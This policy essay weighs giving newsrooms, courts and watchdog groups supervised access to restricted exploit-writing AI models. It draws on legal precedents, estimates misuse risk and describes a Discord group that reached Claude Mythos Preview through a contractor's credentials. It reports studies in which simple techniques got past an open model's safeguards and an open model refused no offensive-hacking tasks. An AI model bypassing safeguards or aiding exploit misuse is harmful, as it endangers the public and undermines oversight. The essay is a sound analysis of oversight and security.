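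How well penalties deter misuse also depends on what the user has to lose. A lawyer who breaks a protective order risks losing a license and a client and having to pay a large bill. A blogger in another country may have no license or client to lose and may be out of the court's reach, so the program would have to rely more on controlling the room and the equipment.

### Why neither suits the press

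People with access to classified information sign a secrecy agreement that normally lasts for life. Many, including CIA officers, must also submit their writing for government review before publishing it.

In 1977, Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without first submitting it to the agency for review. The government agreed, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still made him give up all his profits because he had broken his agreement to submit it.

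A reporter who accepted those terms would have to send each story to the organization it was about. The reviewer would learn what the reporter knew before readers did, and a dishonest reviewer could delay the story or cut embarrassing parts by calling them sensitive. The duty would also outlast the project, so a reporter who later learned the same facts from a source might have to prove where they came from.

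Protective orders have a similar fault. They usually allow people to use the material only for the lawsuit and require them to return or destroy it afterwards. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), a religious leader sued a newspaper over its articles about him, and a judge barred the paper from publishing information about donors and members that it obtained through the lawsuit. The Supreme Court upheld the order, partly because the paper could still publish the same facts if it got them elsewhere. A newsroom testing a restricted model has no other source for its results, so a similar order would prevent it from publishing them.

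Rules for reporters who traveled with American troops during the 2003 invasion of Iraq came closer to what the press needs. Commanders could offer access to sensitive information if the reporter agreed to a security review. Reviewers could remove sensitive details, such as those about future operations, but could not make editorial changes. The equivalent for AI models would be a ban on publishing working exploits and instructions for bypassing safeguards. The reporter could publish everything else, including the finding that the developer's claim was false. A neutral reviewer, rather than the developer, should apply the ban.

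### Reading secrets and using tools

A security clearance is meant to stop people from disclosing secrets. Nobody can take back a secret once it is published, which is one reason the duty of secrecy lasts so long. The main danger with a restricted model is what a user does with it. A reporter can describe what Mythos did in a test without giving readers the ability to repeat it.

Unlike a secret document, a model also does new work each time someone uses it. A person with a login for a week can produce exploits for programs that nobody had in mind when the access began. But access to a model is easier to undo, because the developer can cut off the login, while nobody can make a reader forget a document. Once the login is cut off, only the outputs that the user has kept remain dangerous.

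A review room for source code prevents copying, and it hardly matters that the reader can remember a few lines. But a short exploit may be only a few lines long, so a room for using a restricted model needs more than a ban on USB sticks. If the model has no outside network connection, it can't attack anyone during the session, however badly the user behaves. The user could test it against copies of vulnerable software inside the room, and a reviewer could check whatever leaves.

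Hurel and colleagues assign the highest overall risk rating to permission to change the model's internals. For a user who only sends prompts, they rate the risk of bypassed safeguards as high and the risk of weaponization, or using the model to cause real harm, as medium. These ratings apply to outside evaluators in general, who often test models that still have their safeguards. If the developer has removed the safeguards, the user has none to bypass, and an assessor should probably rate weaponization higher.

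### What a program for AI models could borrow

Charnock and colleagues list document-review rooms, escorts and personnel screening among the precautions used in other industries. Someone other than the developer should run the room, perhaps a court or university. When Senate staff investigated the CIA's torture of prisoners, they had to read the agency's files in a building it had leased, on computers it supplied. The CIA's inspector general found in 2014 that agency employees had improperly accessed the staff's files. With an independently run room, the developer could still monitor for attacks without reading the testers' notes.

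Requiring people to work in a particular room excludes those who can't travel, so some projects would need remote access. Charnock and colleagues suggest interfaces that let evaluators use some deeper tools without giving them the model's parameters. They also discuss secure enclaves, protected computing environments that could hide the model's details from the tester. Enclaves still need to become more efficient and easier to run, and they require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

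Applied to AI models, the need-to-know rule would mean approving a few named people to use one model version for one project, until a set date. Hurel and colleagues warn about access that stays open after the work is over, and rate it a high risk when users can change the model or reach the computers it runs on. They recommend logins that expire automatically and a search for dormant accounts. A reporter who moves to another newspaper would then lose access without anyone having to remember to remove it.

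The applicant would disclose the named users' employers and recent sources of income, as experts do under the model protective order, but reporters should not have to disclose their confidential sources or the story they expect to write. A developer that objected on grounds of misuse would have to show, as the owner of source code does, that the risk outweighed the need for access even if the AI model were used only in a supervised room.

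Some standard terms for evaluators would also need to change. Hurel and colleagues propose that evaluators tell the developer about dangerous dual-use capabilities within a fixed number of hours of finding them. This would give the developer time to protect the public, but it would also warn it that a critical story was coming. A newsroom could send the developer the technical details through the neutral reviewer without sharing its conclusions.

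In a lawsuit, the court already has the power to settle these disputes. Elsewhere, the neutral panel would settle them, and it could also borrow the idea that withholding information should have consequences. Suppose Anthropic says its safeguards would have stopped a particular attack, then refuses a test the panel has approved. The panel could publish the refusal and list the claim as unverified, and a regulator could stop counting the claim as evidence of safety.

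## How much misuse risk the extra recipients add

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview for selected organizations only. A few people in a private Discord chat began using it the same day. They had been using it regularly for two weeks when Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported their access. They still had access when the story came out, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

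SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group got in with the credentials of a member who worked for an outside contractor that did evaluation work for Anthropic. The group guessed where to find the model from Anthropic's past naming habits, which had leaked through another company.

Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the contractor's environment, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. There is little doubt that the group had access, because it gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. It is less certain what the group did with the model. An anonymous source said it had not used Mythos for cybersecurity work, and the group reportedly described its motive as curiosity. Anthropic was responding to "a report claiming unauthorized access",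 so it is unclear whether its own monitoring had detected anything.

The program admitted only a few organizations but clearly gave many people access. David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the roughly 40 companies in the program, which made a leak almost inevitable. He also concluded that China must already have the model, but his only evidence was how easily the Discord group got it. The leak apparently came through one of Anthropic's suppliers, not through any of the selected organizations, so rejecting every newspaper would not have prevented it. But each new recipient brings its own staff and suppliers, and some of the institutions that might apply have worse security than the companies already admitted.

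### Newsrooms, watchdog groups and courts as targets

Governments have put great effort into breaking into reporters' phones. An international group of journalists showed how widely governments had used Pegasus, an Israeli company's spyware, against journalists and civil-society leaders, according to Reuters Institute's *Two Italian journalists’ phones were infiltrated with spyware*. The Record reports that in January 2025, WhatsApp accused another company, Paragon, of targeting about 90 WhatsApp users with spyware called Graphite.

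In April 2025, Apple warned a group of iPhone users that someone had targeted them with advanced spyware. Two journalists let researchers examine their phones, and Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught* (2025) gave the first forensic confirmation that Paragon's Graphite spyware had infected iPhones. The victims didn't have to click on anything, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Journalists Targeted by Paragon Spyware, Citizen Lab Confirms*, so training reporters to recognize suspicious links would not have helped. Spyware on a phone can capture sign-in codes sent to that phone, though it doesn't automatically give an attacker access to an AI model on a laptop.

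Attackers also target newsrooms' own systems. In June 2025, The Washington Post discovered that someone had broken into several journalists' email accounts, and it reset all staff login credentials the next night (Bloomberg, *Washington Post Probes Hack of Journalist Email Accounts*, 2025). The victims included reporters covering China and national security, and company officials suspected a foreign government (Paganini, *State-sponsored hackers compromised the email accounts of several Washington Post journalists*, 2025).

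In September 2026, an attacker took over an employee's account at the Japanese media group Nikkei and sent about 9,000 phishing emails, some of them to journalists' sources. *Japanese media group Nikkei discloses intrusions targeting employees and users* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a second hijacked account, which an intruder first entered in late July. Nikkei learned of this intrusion from Google in early August.

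Four New Zealand media companies were hit by cyberattacks within ten days in late 2026 (Schmidt (2026), in *The Spinoff is latest media company to be hit by cyber attack*). Two newspapers did not appear for at least two days, and the Otago Daily Times had to lay out its pages by hand (Oliver (2026), in *Hacked! Two media organisations have been targeted by cyber attacks*). These attacks show weak defenses, but most of the reported damage was to publishing systems and customer data. The hijacked accounts at the Post and Nikkei are better evidence of the risk to a restricted model, because an intruder who controls a reporter's work account can more easily get into the reporter's other accounts.

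Among these recipients, courts have had the longest known intrusion. Bloomberg's *Russian Hackers Lurked in US Courts for Years, Took Sealed Files* (2025) reports that hackers spent years inside the US federal courts' filing system and searched specifically for sealed records. They used stolen credentials and a flaw in an outdated server, and investigators found evidence that they worked for Russia. The courts announced only in May 2025 that they had begun to require more than a password for the records system. Anthropic requires more than a password even for Defense Access, its lowest tier.

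Leiserson (2025), in *What to Make of the U.S. Federal Court Breach(es)*, traces the intrusions to at least 2020 and explains why the courts struggled to end them. Local courts customize their own systems, and nobody has the power to run them all as a single network. Shutting the system down for repairs would have interrupted nearly all federal litigation, so officials kept it running and paid for monitoring, which left less money to replace it. Bloomberg Law's *US Courts Speed Up Plans for New Case System After Cyber Attacks* (2026) reported that the judiciary said in March 2026 it would adopt the replacement two to three years early. Meanwhile, some courts have gone back to accepting sealed documents only on paper.

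The companies already admitted have far more security staff than the extra recipients. JPMorganChase said in 2019 that more than 3,000 of its people worked on cybersecurity, and Microsoft said in 2024 that it had the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on security. A small newsroom or human-rights group may have one IT person, who also handles routine support. The federal courts hired a team from Palo Alto Networks to help with their breach, and that company later became one of the first to get Mythos.

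A large security staff doesn't guarantee safety. A person familiar with the incident told AP (2026) that someone breached an unclassified CIA system in November 2026. Large companies also have more people to trick and more forgotten servers. An eight-person spyware lab whose staff all use hardware keys could plausibly protect its access better than a bank with 75 approved users.

### Calculating the added harm

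The added risk depends on more than how often these institutions get hacked. For each new recipient, it is the product of four factors:

- **Compromise:** the chance that an outsider gains control of the recipient's access during a year
- **Misuse:** the chance that the intruder uses it harmfully before anyone detects the intrusion
- **Harm:** the average damage from such a misuse
- **Added share:** the share of that damage that attackers could not have caused without this access

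The total added harm is the sum of these products over the new recipients. An institution can have a high chance of compromise and still add little harm if one of the other factors is close to zero.

Suppose 50 newsrooms, watchdog groups and courts get direct access to a model that can write exploits. For illustration, assume each recipient has a 4 percent chance of being compromised a year, each compromise has a 20 percent chance of leading to misuse, and each misuse causes an average of $10 million in harm. On average, that means two compromises, 0.4 misuses and $4 million in harm a year. If we also assume attackers could have caused 70 percent of that harm without this access, the added harm is $1.2 million a year.

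The same formula covers impostors if their chance of compromise is set to 100 percent, since they control the access from the first day. Under these assumptions, admitting one impostor adds as many compromises as admitting 25 genuine newsrooms. The impostor is probably worse, because impostors usually apply to misuse the model, while someone who hacks a reporter may only want to identify the reporter's sources.

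### Two ways to count compromises

By June 2026, about 200 organizations had access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Law. Suppose, again as an illustration, that each has a 1 percent chance of being compromised in a year. The chance that none is compromised is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 percent, so the chance of at least one compromise is about 87 percent. Adding 50 recipients, each with a 4 percent chance, raises the chance of at least one compromise to about 98 percent.

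Admitting newsrooms doubles the expected number of compromises, from two a year to four, but raises the chance of at least one by only 11 percentage points. That chance is already 87 percent without them and can't exceed 100, so even a large number of risky recipients can't raise it much, while the expected number rises with each one added. Someone who wants to admit newsrooms could correctly cite the small rise in the chance of a compromise, and an opponent could just as correctly cite the doubling.

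The type of access determines whether the gatekeeper should focus on the chance of at least one leak or the expected number of leaks. If one leak releases everything, as when a thief copies the model itself and posts it online, a second leak adds little, so the chance of at least one matters more. But a newsroom would normally get a login. Someone who steals a login can do damage until the developer cuts it off, and the next thief does separate damage to different victims. The expected number is therefore the better guide for logins, and it still matters even though Mythos has already leaked once.

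The argument that a leak is likely anyway also depends on the existing recipients being fairly insecure. If each had a 0.1 percent chance of compromise instead of 1 percent, the chance of at least one compromise among them would be only 18 percent, and adding the 50 newcomers would raise it to 89 percent.

These chances hold only if recipients fail independently, which newsrooms may not do. In November 2026, criminals hid code that steals card details on the subscription pages of about 80 major US newspapers at once. They put it in a payment tool that all the newspapers got from the same supplier (Cimpanu, 2026, *Card stealer found on 80 major US news sites*). If 50 newsrooms all signed in to a restricted model through one supplier with a 4 percent chance of compromise, the expected number of compromised newsrooms would still be two. But there would be a 4 percent chance of all 50 being compromised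 at the same time, instead of an 87 percent chance of at least one. A developer's security team could probably handle two stolen logins a year much more easily than 50 in one night.

### How restrictions change the result

The table starts with the example above and changes one restriction at a time. All of the numbers are illustrative.

| Arrangement for the 50 institutions | What changes | Added harm per year |
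|---|---|---|
| Direct access, 20 users each | Nothing | $1.2 million |
| Five users each | Compromise falls from 4% to 1% | $300,000 |
| Detection in two days instead of ten | Misuse falls from 20% to about 5% | About $300,000 |
| Malware analysis only, no exploit writing | Harm falls to $1 million and the added share to 10% | $40,000 |
| Supervised use in a secure room | Compromise falls to 0.5% and misuse to 5% | About $38,000 |
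| One approved lab does the work for all 50 | One recipient instead of 50, with a 10% chance of compromise because it is a more attractive target | $60,000 |

The seat cap works this well only if attackers steal individual logins. If each login has a 0.2 percent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is about 4 percent with 20 logins and about 1 percent with five. Someone who takes over the administrator's account or the newsroom's whole network gets in however many seats there are.

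For the detection row, suppose an intruder takes an average of 40 days to do something harmful, and the newsroom or the developer takes an average of ten days to notice. If each event has a constant daily chance of happening, harm comes first in 10 out of 50 cases, or 20 percent. With detection in two days, it comes first in 2 out of 42. With detection in 400 days, it comes first in 400 out of 440, or 91 percent. The federal courts' filing system was in that last situation, Nikkei's second account was closer to the first, and the Discord group had at least two weeks.

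Because the factors multiply, modest restrictions work well together. A limit of five users and detection within two days would reduce the added harm to about $75,000, a sixteenth of the original figure, without sending anyone to a secure room.

### What attackers could do with open models

Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it. A criminal who can download an equally good model gains little by stealing a newsroom's login. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that people can run such a model on private systems that nobody monitors, and that its developer can't take it back. A criminal would therefore have reason to prefer it to a stolen account that somebody may be watching, unless the account gives access to a much more capable model.

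Open models are several months behind closed ones in hacking. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI compared models on an index of cyber skills. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In July, the AI Security Institute had estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The gap may be smaller in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open model 93 days behind in early December.

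An open model can be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable. When CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, assessed GLM-5.3's predecessor in July, it found hacking skills similar to those of a closed model released only four months before it. But Mythos Preview had come out between the two releases, and CAISI still judged the open model "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American ones. A stolen login therefore becomes more valuable after each jump in closed models' abilities and loses value as open models catch up.

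Other models caught up with Mythos Preview fairly quickly. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in making unguarded models look dangerous. But outsiders got similar results. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. It turned them into working attacks on six recent releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

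Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and the weights of a comparable open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, became available five months later, in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two did about equally well on three simulated networks with stronger defenses than the institute's earlier ones, though neither model completed the hardest one.

So the added risk depends heavily on the model's age. A login for the newest Mythos could give a thief abilities that won't be freely available for about half a year, while a login for Mythos 5 would now give a thief little that Kimi doesn't. A gatekeeper could reduce the risk by giving courts and newsrooms a version about six months old whenever that is enough to answer their question. Court disputes often concern an older version. The developer would have to keep old versions running, since Anthropic's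 current tiers start with Mythos 5.1. A reporter testing a claim about the latest release would still need access to that release.

Nobody has measured how a gap in months translates into a share of harm. The 30 percent in the example is a guess for a fairly new model, and the true figure also depends on who the intruder is. A major intelligence service that hacks a newspaper probably has strong tools already, so the newspaper's login adds little to what it can do, while a small criminal group has more to gain.

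### Whether biology differs

The cyber figures don't transfer directly to biology, and the AI Security Institute warns against inferring anything about other capabilities from its results. There is some evidence that the gap is also short in biology. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that the earlier GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks, and that the model refused none of the offensive-hacking or dual-use biology tasks in the test. But that comparison didn't include Mythos, so we can infer little from it about what a thief would gain from the most capable restricted models.

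The larger difference is in the harm. A software maker can repair a flaw within days and send the repair to everyone who uses the program, but there is no equivalent for a new disease. A biological attack also requires materials, equipment and practical skill that a model can't supply, which makes success much less likely. But the loss would be so large that even a tiny chance of it can account for most of the average harm. If one misuse in 10,000 led to an epidemic that cost $1 trillion, that alone would add $100 million to the average harm of a misuse, ten times the figure for hacking in the example.

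Courts and newsrooms also rarely need a model's help with biology, except to check a developer's claims about bioweapons, and a specialist laboratory could do that for them. A gatekeeper can therefore relax the cyber safeguards for a lab that investigates spyware and leave the biology safeguards in place, as Anthropic's separate programs already allow.

### When access is worth granting

Granting access is worthwhile if the better oversight is expected to prevent more harm than the access adds. In the example, direct access for the 50 institutions adds $1.2 million of harm a year. If that access gave them a 1 percent chance each year of exposing a problem in time to prevent serious harm, the harm prevented would have to exceed $120 million for access to be worthwhile. If they worked in a supervised room with the same chance of success, it would only have to exceed about $4 million.

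This also means that a gatekeeper should compare direct access with supervised access, not only with no access. Moving from the supervised room to direct access adds about $1.16 million in expected harm, so direct access would have to prevent at least that much more harm than supervised access does. It might do so for a spyware lab that receives infected phones every day and can't wait for a room, but probably not for a newspaper that needs a single six-week test.

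Oversight should count as a benefit of a given kind of access only if it depends on that access. Oversight that makes a coup less likely, for example, mainly requires access to the logs of powerful users, which doesn't give anyone an exploit. So although even a small reduction in the chance of a coup is very valuable, it does little to justify riskier kinds of access.

The fiftieth newsroom adds about as much risk as the first if its security is the same, but it probably adds less oversight, because 49 others can already test the same claims. A few institutions that share their findings may therefore provide most of the benefit. A later recipient can still add substantial oversight if it covers something the others all miss, for instance if it is the only one that works in the language of a country where the government is misusing AI.

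The open-weight gap is the best-established input, since several groups using different methods got estimates that differ by only a few months. The number of organizations with Mythos was public in June, but it may have changed because Anthropic has since opened its tiers to applicants. There are individual examples of how long intruders go unnoticed, but no average for newsrooms or courts. The harm per misuse and the harm that oversight would prevent are guesses, and either could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

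The chance of compromise is also mostly a guess, even for the companies that already have access. About 50 organizations had Mythos for eight weeks, and about 200 had it for the next four months, which adds up to roughly 75 years of access. Even if no recipient lost control of its access in that time, each recipient's chance of compromise could still be as high as 4 percent a year at the 95 percent confidence level. The public record therefore can't show that their risk is below the 4 percent assumed for newsrooms, and it would not include a theft that nobody noticed.

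Detection time is easier to measure. With the institution's consent, a security assessor could use one of its approved logins the way a thief would, but on harmless targets, and count the days until someone disabled it.
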